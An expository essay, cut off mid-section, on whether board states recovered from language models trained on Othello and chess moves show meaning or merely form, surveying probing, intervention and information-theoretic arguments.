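# Is a world state recovered from a language model only a function of its input?

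## The objection and the debate it belongs to

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to predict which symbol comes next. It is not explicitly taught about game boards, characters or maps, but researchers can sometimes read off the position on a board, the situation in a story or the location of a city from the numbers it computes along the way. Many people take this as a sign that models learn something about what the text describes, and not just patterns in the text itself.

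One objection to that inference, which has no settled name, is called the *input-function objection* here. In a board game, the moves so far determine where every piece stands, and anyone predicting the next move has good reason to track the pieces. According to the objection, a model that tracks them has therefore done what its training rewards, using only strings of symbols, and finding the board inside it shows nothing about meaning. The argument sounds convincing, but it combines several claims, and separating them requires a few technical terms, a definition of meaning and the rules of one board game.

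### Looking inside a predictor

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *next-token prediction*, the model takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. A training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that did follow and adjusts the model's internal settings to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this across the whole body of text. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) stress in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the training task alone does not determine how the model comes to predict well. The model might tally which words tend to follow which, or it might do something much more elaborate.

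To find out, researchers have to look at the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer between input and output. They usually do this with a *probe*, a small classifier. They run the model on many inputs for which they already know the answer to some question (such as whether a square is black, white or empty), record the activations, and train the probe to predict the answer from them. Then they test it on new inputs. A *linear probe* can use only a weighted sum of the activations, so it succeeds only where the network already represents the information in a simple way.

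The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that more powerful probes are harder to interpret because the activations might be just a compressed copy of the input. A strong enough probe could then work out the world state from that copy itself, even if the model had not.

Even a good linear probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Researchers test whether the network uses it with an *intervention*. They change the activations partway through the computation until the probe's output changes from, say, black to white. Then they let the computation continue and check whether the prediction changes as it should if the piece were white.

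### Form, meaning and an octopus

The debate over what such findings mean began before the board-game findings. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, it started with a blog post and a reply, which set off a long argument on Twitter in 2018. That argument led to *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), a paper by two linguists. Most later writers either adopt or attack its definitions.

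Bender and Koller define *form* as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. *Meaning* is a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke, such as getting someone to open a window. To understand e is to recover i from it. A further relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s, which stays constant across all the contexts in which people use the expression. They don't commit to a theory of s, but they require that s have an interpretation, such as a way of testing it for truth against a model of the world. Intents can also be about abstract worlds. Their examples are bank accounts and computer file systems, so the definition does not rule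 out a game board.

"Climbing towards NLU" argues that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". The reason given is that training data containing only expressions carry too little signal about which intents or conventional meanings go with them, and more text of the same sort does not help.

Bender and Koller illustrate the thesis with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and telegraph each other through an undersea cable. O, a brilliant octopus who has never seen either island, taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies very accurately. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place, which works for small talk. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. O has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, and can only repeat something B used to say in similar-looking exchanges ("Cool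 idea, great job!"). Later, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, but O can't offer any. Bender and Koller add that where O's earlier replies passed as B's, A had supplied the meaning herself.

They also give an example that is more relevant here, in which a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without any sample inputs or outputs, and then asked to run a program. They define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs, and argue that the source code alone gives a learner no information on how to execute it.

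### Othello and the crow

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. One player uses black discs and the other uses white. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

White discs start on E4 and D5, and black discs on D4 and E5. Black plays E3. The white disc on E4 is then between black discs on E3 and E5, so it turns black. White can answer only on D3, F3 or F5. If white chooses D3, the black disc on D4 is between white discs on D3 and D5, so it turns white.

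The record of this game so far is two tokens, E3 and D3. Anyone who has the rules and the starting position can use these tokens to work out the *state* of the game after two moves: white holds D3, D4 and D5, black holds E3, E4 and E5, and the other 58 squares are empty. The state also determines the best prediction of the next move. If the players choose at random among their legal moves, the best prediction after E3 gives one third each to D3, F3 and F5, and zero to everything else.

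Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network only on records of this kind. It learned to predict legal moves almost without error. Using probes and interventions, they found that its activations represented the state of the board and that its predictions depended on this representation.

In The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023), Li uses a parable to explain why this seemed important. You and a friend often play Othello, saying nothing but the moves. A crow outside the window can hear you but cannot see the board. After many games it begins to call out moves, and they are nearly always legal. One day you find two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out in a grid that matches your last game. During the next game your friend rearranges the seeds. The crow looks at them and calls a move that is legal only in the rearranged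 position. The seeds stand for what the probes find, and rearranging them stands for the intervention.

Li does not comment on whether the crow understands anything or is intelligent. He claims only that it has a representation of the game which people can interpret and control. He describes his opponents as holding two views, and cites Bender and Koller for them. The first is that models trained to guess the next word cannot learn meanings. The second is that their performance comes from "surface statistics", a long list of correlations with no model of whatever produces the text. One can hold either view without the other, and Bender and Koller grant that models learn some reflection of meaning in the form. A recovered board is strong evidence against the second view. It is evidence against the first only if the board counts as meaning rather than as a reflection of meaning in the form,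 and the experiment alone does not show which it is.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, went further than Li. In *Does AI Understand the World?* (2023), he wrote that the Othello work is a compelling demonstration that large language models build world models, and he had little doubt that models trained on human text build them too. He cautioned that there is no agreed scientific test of understanding, which makes the question a philosophical one, but he was comfortable saying that such models understand the world to some extent.

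Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, asks how much of this the evidence supports, and answers by comparing using a map with making one. Suppose two systems have the same accurate map of six places and the same method for finding routes, so they answer every question about that map identically. Both then receive a full report on the fifteen possible connections among six places in a new environment. One system builds a new map from the report, while the other keeps using the old one. Questions about the old map could not have revealed this difference. Similarly, Wu argues, the interventions support the claim that the Othello network has acquired a board representation and uses it to predict, but they do not show that the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples. The paper acknowledges that Ng never said it could, so the objection marks the limits of his claim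 more than it refutes it.

Wu grants that the representation has meaningful content and asks which abilities come with it. But those who raise the input-function objection deny that the recovered board gives any reason to speak of content at all.

### The argument in three premises

Written out, the input-function objection runs like this:

1. The input determines the state. Given the rules of Othello, the same list of moves always yields the same board.
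2. Any good predictor must encode the state. Without the board, a program could not tell which moves are legal.
3. What a system computes from form in order to predict form is itself form.

Therefore, recovering the state from a model's activations is no step toward semantics. The model has only modelled form.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about games and prediction that one can check with a rulebook, a proof or an experiment. Premise 3 concerns how to classify the result. Without it, an objector could say that the recovered board was to be expected, but not that it has no bearing on meaning. The same reasoning might also seem to confine human perception to stimulation of the sense organs, since that is all perception starts from.

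This argument is a reconstruction. None of the writers quoted here states all of it, and some who state a part reject the conclusion. A reader's comment under Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* probably comes closest. The commenter wonders how a match between activations and board could show whether a model has learned more than the statistics of the moves, given that "Any specific sequence of moves would result in a specific state of the board." The commenter concedes that several sequences can lead to the same board, but asks whether that isn't a statistical relation too. The commenter is stating premise 1 and, if "statistical" stands in for "form", something like premise 3.

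*Large language models learn to represent the world*, a January 2023 forum post about the Othello experiment, presents an argument related to premise 2. Its author admits being unable to refute it. The argument is that in most positions, the legal moves reveal most of the board. Anything that can tell which moves are legal must therefore contain something from which the board is more or less recoverable, so a successful probe adds little to the fact that the network plays legally. Interventions might also add little, because altering the recovered board could amount to altering the list of legal moves. This argument does not concern meaning, and in a later review of the post, its author still counted the experiment as good evidence that networks can build models that are more than symbol-pushing.

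Beckmann and Queloz attribute a more general version of the objection to an imagined sceptic. The sceptic argues that a model learning to predict sequences from a complicated process has to organize its predictions around internal variables, and that efficient compression forces these to correlate with the variables of the process. So a feature inside a model that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge need not be *about* the bridge. The argument works without premise 1, because it doesn't require the text to fix the facts. Beckmann and Queloz reply that correlation isn't enough for representation, and that a representation must also play a causal part in the model's behaviour and help explain why that behaviour succeeds. Interventions can provide evidence about whether it does. Whether causal use is enough for content depends on the theory of content, and an objector can still say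 that a wheel inside a machine may be causally useful without being about anything.

Even Li accepts much of the factual basis for the objection. He calls the board a "sufficient statistic" of the moves, meaning a summary that keeps all their information useful for predicting the next move.

Bender and Koller do not make this argument. They wrote before the Othello experiment, and they do not claim that whatever the input determines must count as form. The closest they come is a remark on "deep syntax". They write that graphs of the semantic dependencies in a sentence could perhaps be learned from form alone, and that this is one reason meaning cannot simply be a relation between form and such graphs. Someone who regards the Othello board as a kind of deep syntax for move lists could build the objection from this remark.

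In the Java example, however, the text of an ordinary program and the rules of Java together fix what the program returns for a given input, much as moves and rules fix a board. Bender and Koller call that function from inputs to outputs the program's *meaning*. They argue that a model cannot learn this meaning because its training data contain the code but never show what the code does. Game records differ because every next move must obey the rules and so gives evidence of them. By Bender and Koller's definitions, then, something can be fixed by a text without being form, and premise 3 needs support that their paper does not provide.

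### What "trivial" might mean

The objection that the recovered state is trivial covers at least four complaints, and one can be right even if another is wrong.

One claim is that the state holds *no new information*, which is correct for Othello. The rules, the starting position and the moves E3 and D3 fully determine the resulting board. A board usually contains less information than the record of moves, because different orders of play can lead to the same position.

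Another is that getting from input to state takes *no hard computation*. This does not follow from the lack of new information. The product of two very long numbers contains no information beyond the numbers themselves, but computing it still takes work. How much computation is needed depends on the game. In chess, as Beckmann and Queloz observe, one can tell fairly directly from the moves that a black knight is on D4. In Othello, a single move may flip discs in several directions at once, so a disc that black placed on E5 three moves ago may well be white by now.

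Another objection is that the finding is unsurprising. It would not surprise someone who had reasoned from premise 2 and so expected a board inside the network, but it would surprise someone who thought that networks memorize correlations. Researchers also disagreed on the related question of understanding. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell reports, language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense.

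Only the complaint that the state has *no content beyond the symbols* bears directly on semantics. It means that the board in the network is about nothing except moves and their arrangement, which does not follow from the other complaints. Suppose a woman reads in a timetable that the last bus leaves at 23:40. She has no information about the departure that the timetable lacks, she did no hard computing, and nobody is surprised that she knows, but what she knows is still about a bus. An objector will answer that she already knew about buses, while the network was trained only on lists of moves.

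## What was recovered from models trained on game moves

The Othello experiment grew out of an earlier one on chess. Both games suit this kind of research because a short program can compute the exact position from any list of moves, whereas nobody can compute the exact situation a newspaper article describes. Researchers can therefore check what they find in a network against the actual position.

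### Asking a chess model where the pieces are

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) studied state tracking without probes. They wrote each move as its starting square followed by its destination square, so a knight's move from g1 to f3 becomes the two tokens "g1" and "f3". This notation doesn't specify which piece is moving, and it lets an experimenter stop halfway through a move.

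After the moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, for example, White still has a bishop on f1. If the experimenter gives the model these moves and adds "f1", the model's next token predicts where the bishop will go. The rules allow e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. An answer of g1 would suggest that the model has failed to track which piece is on f1, because bishops can't move sideways. An answer of g2 would suggest that it has failed to track the pawn there.

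A prediction of where a piece will go also depends on the rules and on strategy. To test only for where a piece is now, Toshniwal and colleagues trained a second version on games in which a letter for the piece type preceded some moves. At test time, they used a game record without these letters and added one at the end. After the six moves above, the model should follow "N" with f3 or b1, where white's knights are.

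Toshniwal and colleagues trained both versions on 200,000 games and tested them on 1,000 positions, each more than 50 moves into a game. When given a letter for the type of piece that moved next in the real game, the version trained with letters always named the square of a piece of that type that could legally move. For other types of piece, it did so 99.6% of the time. The letters helped this version somewhat, since each one revealed what stood on the square written after it. The version trained without letters still completed 97.7% of moves legally when given the starting square from the real game. It completed 91.9% legally when given the square of another piece that could have moved. The researchers attribute this difference to the training data, because people choose sensible moves rather than just any legal ones. When trained on only 15,000 games, this version completed 74.0% of moves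 legally from the real game's starting squares.

Apart from a few special rules, the current position in chess determines which moves are legal, so a program that updated a board after each move could discard the earlier ones. But when Toshniwal and colleagues let a model trained on 50,000 games look back only 50 tokens, the share of its completions that were legal fell from 92.9% to 86.0%. The drop was smaller with more training data. The drop suggests that the model was still working out the position from the record of moves.

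### Probing and editing the Othello network

Correct answers don't show whether or how a model stores a position. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues therefore looked at the activations. They chose Othello because its rules are simpler than those of chess, but it still has far too many possible games to memorize. Their network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The tokens are arbitrary labels, and nothing in the setup indicates that B4 is next to C4.

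The network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not just memorized games, it was trained again without any game that opens with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on new games was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained 64 separate probes, one per square, as *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) recounts. Each had to classify its square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly. They were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% they managed on an untrained network. (A probe that always answers "empty" is wrong about 47% of the time.)

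Nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer and so can combine activations in more complicated ways, did much better. At the seventh layer, their error rate was 26.2% on the untrained network and 1.7% on the trained one. Training therefore made the board much easier to recover, even though an untrained network may preserve some information about the moves.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses this information by picking a square and adjusting the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state. They got the best results by repeating the edit at five successive layers. A single edit was not enough because later layers also use activations from before the edit and can partly restore the square's original state.

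They scored the predictions against the edited board. If that board allowed N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal ones among them plus the legal ones missing. Across 1,000 positions that can arise in real play, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without editing the activations. Each illegal move counts twice because it also takes the place of a legal one, so 0.12 errors means about 60 illegal moves in 1,000 positions. For another 1,000 edited boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit.

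### The trouble with strong probes

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell recalls that the nonlinear probe results did not impress her, because the probes might have been strong enough to work out the board themselves from a compressed copy of the moves. Li and colleagues had trained the probes on the correct boards, which Othello-GPT never saw.

The same probes failed on the untrained network, which partly answers her. But training might only have produced a copy of the moves that a probe could decode more easily. The interventions are harder to explain this way. If the activations contained only a list of moves, editing the board would have to replace that list with one that leads to the new board, and no such list exists for the unreachable boards.

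Mitchell changed her mind about the evidence when a simpler probe worked. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained network but changed the labels. Their linear probes classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Accuracy rose from about 75% with the old labels to 99.6% at the best layer.

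The relabelling matters because of how linear probes work. Suppose a black disc stays on E5 for ten moves. It is "mine" when black is about to play and "yours" when white is. If the network records ownership relative to the current player, the activations for this disc alternate between two values, and those for a white disc alternate between the same two values at the opposite times.

Algebra shows why a linear probe for colour then fails. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when m and s are equal. Suppose a linear probe has access to both numbers and classifies the disc as black whenever am + bs + k is greater than zero, for fixed a, b and k.

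- When m and s are equal, the sum must be positive, so a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0. Adding these gives k > 0.
- When m and s differ, the sum must be negative, so a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0. Adding these gives k < 0.

No choice of weights satisfies both. A nonlinear probe can check whether m and s are equal, and the original probes had probably learned to do this. If so, Mitchell's suspicion was partly right, since the probes did some of the computation themselves. But they only had to add the small step of converting "mine" and "yours" into colours.

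The linear result is also evidence that the network does more than store a compressed copy of the moves. As Li and colleagues note, a weighted sum of the moves is enough to tell whether a square is occupied, since a disc never leaves the board. Who owns the disc generally can't be worked out this way, because captures depend on how later moves combine with earlier ones. A linear probe can't trace these captures, so the network must have computed most of their effects before the probe reads its activations. Mitchell reports that she and some collaborators tried to disprove the finding and failed.

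*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes with the new labels reach 90.8% accuracy at the first layer and 99.5% in the later ones. Much of the board is therefore easy to get roughly right, and the last few percentage points require tracking captures. Linear probes even work on a one-layer version of the network. However, the predictions depended on the board that the probes found only in the deep networks, not in the shallow ones, and probe accuracy alone could not have revealed this difference.

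Nanda and colleagues also simplified the interventions. They added a single fixed vector at each layer, pointing in the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for the chosen square, whereas the older method adjusted activations step by step. Changing a disc's owner left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the older method, compared with 2.72 without intervention. Erasing a disc by pushing its square toward "empty" left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

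### How the network computes the board

The rules of Othello define each position in terms of the previous one. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes the game as a deterministic update that takes the current board and the player to move and returns the next board and player. People follow a game in a similar way, changing a few discs after each move.

Othello-GPT can't track a whole game by updating the board one move at a time. It is a *transformer*, the type of network behind most current language models, and it computes activations for every move in the list, layer by layer. Each layer can use only what earlier layers computed for the moves so far. If the network finishes the board after move 20 at layer 5, it can't use that board to compute the board after move 21 until layer 6. A full game would therefore need about as many layers as it has moves, up to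 60, and the network has eight.

Nanda and colleagues worked out part of what it does instead. A square outside the centre is empty unless its token appears in the list, so empty squares are easy to find. Components called *attention heads* carry information about which squares the players have used from earlier positions in the list to later ones. After the first set of heads, a linear probe can distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads take information only from every other move, and so only from one player's moves. This fits the finding that the network represents discs as "mine" and "yours". The network also represents which discs the latest move has flipped.

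Working out who owns each disc is harder. In mid-2024, a group of student researchers in a training programme run by Nanda published *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, in which they examined individual *neurons*, the small units that make up part of each layer. One neuron implements roughly this rule:

> If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then shift B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours".

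The rule is a reasonable guess. A4 is on the edge of the board, and the move there must have captured something. If B4 and C4 contain discs, the opponent may well have trapped them between A4 and a disc on D4, and all of these discs would now be the opponent's. But the capture may have been in another direction, and B4 or C4 may still belong to the player about to move. In that case the neuron pushes the board toward a wrong answer, which later layers usually correct. The rule applies only to these squares, so the same pattern elsewhere on the board requires other neurons.

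The students found something similar in how the network gets from the board to legal moves. They counted 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a move legal. For 75.2% of these, they found a neuron in the middle or later layers that almost perfectly detected either the arrangement or a small group of arrangements allowing the same move. Their best guess was that the network adds up many rules that are often right, rather than using a single compact procedure for Othello. They could not rule out that it also has such a procedure.

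Mitchell compares this to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the planets' motions, and contrasts it with a mechanical model of the solar system. She wants a world model to be abstract, easy to use, and causally involved in what the system does. The Othello network meets the causal condition, but its rules would not carry over to a 10 × 10 board.

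A commenter on the students' post doubts that the contrast between rules and algorithm is so clear. An ordinary program for finding legal moves is a few nested loops, but a processor running it performs a long series of local checks. If it performed them all at once, an observer could easily mistake them for many unrelated rules. The commenter suggests asking whether a short description could generate all the rules. If so, the network might be running a neat algorithm in parallel. Another commenter tried to think of a tidier method that would fit a network of this shape and didn't come up with much.

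Finding such neurons by hand is slow, so Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They used *decision trees*, which are chains of yes-or-no questions. For each neuron, they trained a tree to predict its activation from the contents of the squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped, with at most four questions in a row. In one of the later layers, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The researchers could then turn the trees into readable rules, such as that a neuron is active when a certain diagonal makes a move legal.

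They tested the rules by switching off the neurons associated with one arrangement that makes a square playable. The probability of the move fell by an average of 0.057 in positions where that arrangement made it legal, and by 0.031 where a different arrangement did. Outside the centre of the board, it fell to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group of positions and 0.76% of the second.

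This tenfold difference is good evidence that the neurons do what their rules describe. But in most of the targeted cases the move kept much of its probability, so the network must have other ways of finding it. Singh and colleagues cite work by Maar (2025) on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones and don't work by such rules. Their own trees would also miss any neuron whose rule combines five conditions.

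### What the experiments support

There is strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses the board it computes, but this does not show that every prediction depends on a complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move onward, the network sometimes computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. This became more common toward the end of the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are playable. They suspect that a simpler method is then enough, such as checking whether an empty square has the right sort of neighbours. But editing the network's computed board late in the game still changed its predictions almost as reliably as earlier in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use more than one method at once.

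How a network uses the board depends on what it learned to predict. Li and colleagues trained another copy on about 112,000 games between strong human players, then measured how much changing each square affected each network's top prediction. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the predicted move legal. In the network trained on human games, many more squares mattered, as expected if it had learned something about which moves are good. But this network was less accurate. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and even the best nonlinear probes misread 9.4% of the squares. It had far fewer games to learn from, so the experiment does not show whether strategy itself makes the board harder to recover.

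The unreachable boards remain the best evidence against the view that the network has learned only correlations between moves. No game in its training data passed through such a position, so it could not have learned which moves tend to follow one. Yet its predictions were almost always legal for the edited board, even though the moves it had received still described the original game. The simplest explanation is that the network represents who holds each square and uses that to work out the legal moves. Defenders of the input-function objection can accept this, since their first two premises would lead them to expect it.

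## What it means for a state to be a function of the input

The first premise of the input-function objection is that the input determines the state. In symbols, s = g(x), where x is the list of moves, s is the resulting board and g is the procedure that computes the board from the moves. This is true for Othello, but g includes the rules of the game, which do not appear in x.

### The rules are not in the moves

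Suppose white has discs on B4, C4 and D4, black has one on E4, and black plays A4. In ordinary Othello, all three white discs turn black. Under a different rule, where only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line change colour, B4 and D4 turn black but C4 stays white. If the two games were identical until this move, they now have the same move records but different boards.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on games with this variant rule, which they call NoMidFlip. One network, built like Othello-GPT, was trained on 40 million random games, half of them ordinary Othello and half NoMidFlip. No label identified which rules a game followed, and many games fit both rule sets for many moves.

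The best prediction then depends on two boards. Say the moves so far are equally probable under both rule sets, and ordinary Othello now allows ten moves while NoMidFlip allows eight. A move that only ordinary Othello allows should get half of 1/10, or 5%. A move that both allow should get 5% plus half of 1/8, or 11.25%. On a scale where 0 means giving every move the same probability and 1 means matching the best prediction, the network scored 0.991 on ordinary games and 0.983 on NoMidFlip games.

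It did this with a largely shared representation of the board. Chawla and colleagues could edit the network's board for one game using linear probes trained on the other, almost as effectively as with probes trained on the same game. The two representations differed mainly for squares on which the games often disagree. The researchers also found a small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers that carries information about which rules apply. For records legal in both games, moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 48% of the probability that the network placed on next moves legal in just one game. By changing the components' activations, the researchers could raise that share to 68% or lower it to 1% without changing the moves in the input.

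The network does not always represent both games' boards equally well when a record fits both sets of rules. In another variant, DelFlank, the discs start spread out, players must move next to one of their own discs, and trapped discs leave the board. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 should still be legal in ordinary Othello at move 10, so a network trained on both games can safely treat longer records that fit both as ordinary Othello. On such records, probes recovered the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with about 67%.

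A last variant, Iago, keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles the tokens, so the token for C4 stands for some other square. In a network trained on ordinary and scrambled games, the probe directions for the two games looked unrelated, but after a rotation one set matched the other almost exactly. When the researchers applied a rotation to activations computed from an ordinary record, the network predicted the right moves in scrambled tokens. The form of the board representation therefore depends very little on which token stands for which square. All of these results come from networks of one size trained on equal mixtures of two games, so they show what such networks can do but don't establish what larger models generally do.

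The premise that the state s is a function of the input x alone leaves out the rules. It should read s = g(x, r), where r stands for the rules, including the starting position. Othello-GPT received x as input but had to learn r from 20 million games, and its weights now hold whatever it learned. A network trained differently could receive the same x and compute a different board.

An objector can correctly reply that r came from the training games, which are also strings of symbols. But this reply changes the premise from one input determining the state to one input and the whole training text determining it together. If the training text contains several rule sets, the input may determine only how probable each board is.

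### Processing adds no information

Once the rules are fixed, the premise does hold for Othello, and one might conclude that the board in the activations is nothing more than the moves in another guise. Information theory has a precise version of this thought. The *mutual information* I(S; X) between a state S and an input X is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about S. If a network computes its activations H from X alone, then

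I(S; H) ≤ I(S; X).

This is the *data processing inequality*. Processing can destroy information about the state, but it cannot create any that the input lacked.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied the inequality to BERT, a Google language model that gives each word in a sentence a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. They assumed that no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, so that one could in principle work out the sentence from its vectors. The assumption is mild because there are far more possible vectors than sentences. Under it, the vectors contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, so we could learn something about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT.

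If the same assumption holds for Othello-GPT, its activations contain as much information about the board before training as after it. Yet the same kind of probe misclassified 26.2% of squares on the untrained network and 1.7% on the trained one, so training must have changed something other than the amount of information.

Every activation of a deterministic network is a function of its input, whether the network has random parameters, recognizes handwritten digits, or has learned only to count its tokens. The description "only a function of the input" therefore can't distinguish a network that tracks the board from one that doesn't, which is a problem for anyone who uses it as a criticism.

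### A ball under three cups

A small example shows what can change while the information stays the same. Three cups sit at places 1, 2 and 3, and a ball starts under the cup at place 1. Swap *a* exchanges the cups at places 1 and 2, *b* exchanges those at places 2 and 3, and *c* exchanges those at places 1 and 3. The input is a list of two swaps, such as *ac*, and the state is the ball's final place.

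After *ac*, the first swap takes the ball to place 2, and the second leaves it there because it involves only places 1 and 3. Working through all nine inputs gives three for each place:

- *aa*, *bb* and *cc* leave the ball at place 1.
- *ac*, *ba* and *cb* leave it at place 2.
- *ab*, *bc* and *ca* leave it at place 3.

The two tokens always determine the answer. Suppose a linear probe reads the answer directly from the tokens. For each place, it adds a weight for the first token, a weight for the second token and a constant to get a score, then picks the place with the highest score. The score for place 1 minus the score for place 2 has the same form, u(first token) + v(second token) + k, where u and v are the differences between the two places' weights and k is the difference between their constants.

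For *aa*, *bb* and *cc*, the probe must favour place 1, so all three differences must be positive. Their sum is

u(a) + u(b) + u(c) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) + 3k.

For *ac*, *ba* and *cb*, the probe must favour place 2, so all three differences must be negative, and so must their sum. But each swap again occurs once as the first token and once as the second, so the sum is the same as before. No choice of weights can get all six inputs right, because this sum would have to be both positive and negative.

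The probe can get five right, but its score for the sixth must then be wrong by the sum of the margins by which the other five are right. A network can avoid this by computing where the ball is after the first swap and then applying the second. If it stores the result as three numbers, one for each place, a linear probe only has to pick the largest. This adds no information about the ball, but it completes the part of the computation that a linear probe cannot do.

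### Usable information and the dispute over probes

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a network might make information easier to extract. They knew of no attempt to define this rigorously, with the possible exception of a 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues on *usable information*. Xu and colleagues choose a class of probes in advance, such as all linear probes, and measure how much the best of them can reduce uncertainty about the state. If the class contains every possible probe, this measure equals ordinary mutual information. With a restricted class, processing can increase usable information, because it can perform computations that no probe in the class can.

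If the six inputs in the cup example are equally probable, whether the ball is in place 1 or place 2 is one bit of information. An unrestricted reader can recover the whole bit from the tokens. A linear reader that turns its scores into probabilities in the standard way recovers none of it, because any confidence that improves its predictions on some inputs worsens them at least as much on others, so it does best by giving each place a probability of one half. After the network has computed the ball's position, a linear reader can recover the whole bit too.

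Usable information therefore depends on the reader, and researchers have disagreed over how to choose one. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried, as Mitchell later did, that a strong probe might compute the answer itself. They proposed training the same kind of probe on a *control task* as well. If the real task is to tell nouns from verbs, for instance, the control task gives each word a random label that stays the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them. Its *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, so a probe that scores 95% on the real task and 60% on the control task has a selectivity of 35 percentage points. In part-of-speech labelling, linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes of similar accuracy.

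Pimentel and colleagues object that this kind of control task looks little like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best possible probe is just a list of words with their labels. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing ones that are bad at memorizing, even though memorizing words is part of knowing a language. They recommend using the most accurate probe available because it gives the best estimate of how much information the representation contains.

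In their own experiments, Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with a baseline that gives each word one fixed vector, whatever the sentence. By the data processing inequality, BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information about parts of speech as the baseline's, because one can recover the word from them. But BERT did better in only five of eleven languages, and slightly worse in the others. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the limited data their probes had to learn from. So even with the best probes they could train, they were measuring how easily a probe could learn to extract the information. They conclude that research should concentrate on ease of extraction, which is close to what defenders of simple probes already wanted.

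Later work has not settled on one measure. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, which also penalizes probes that need a lot of effort to learn the task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. That would make it the least selective probe in the study, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. If the activations clearly represent which word is present, they already contain most of what a probe needs to learn random labels for words.

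Researchers still use control tasks, but they can design them to test for the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used control labels that depended only on position in the chain of reasoning, because the probes might simply detect how far along the chain an activation came from. For Othello-GPT, the untrained network serves as a similar baseline.

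### How hard the function can be

Someone could list every input and its answer for two swaps, but not for long inputs. The important question is then how the work grows with the length of the input. Complexity theory studies this with *circuits*, arrangements of simple gates that each combine a few signals into one. A circuit's *depth* is the length of its longest chain of gates, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another, however much happens in parallel.

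*TC⁰* is the class of problems that circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input, provided that the number of gates does not grow too fast. A single gate can check whether at least a set number of its inputs, such as 50, are on. *NC¹* is the class of problems that circuits can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Every TC⁰ problem is also in NC¹. Most researchers believe that some NC¹ problems are not in TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

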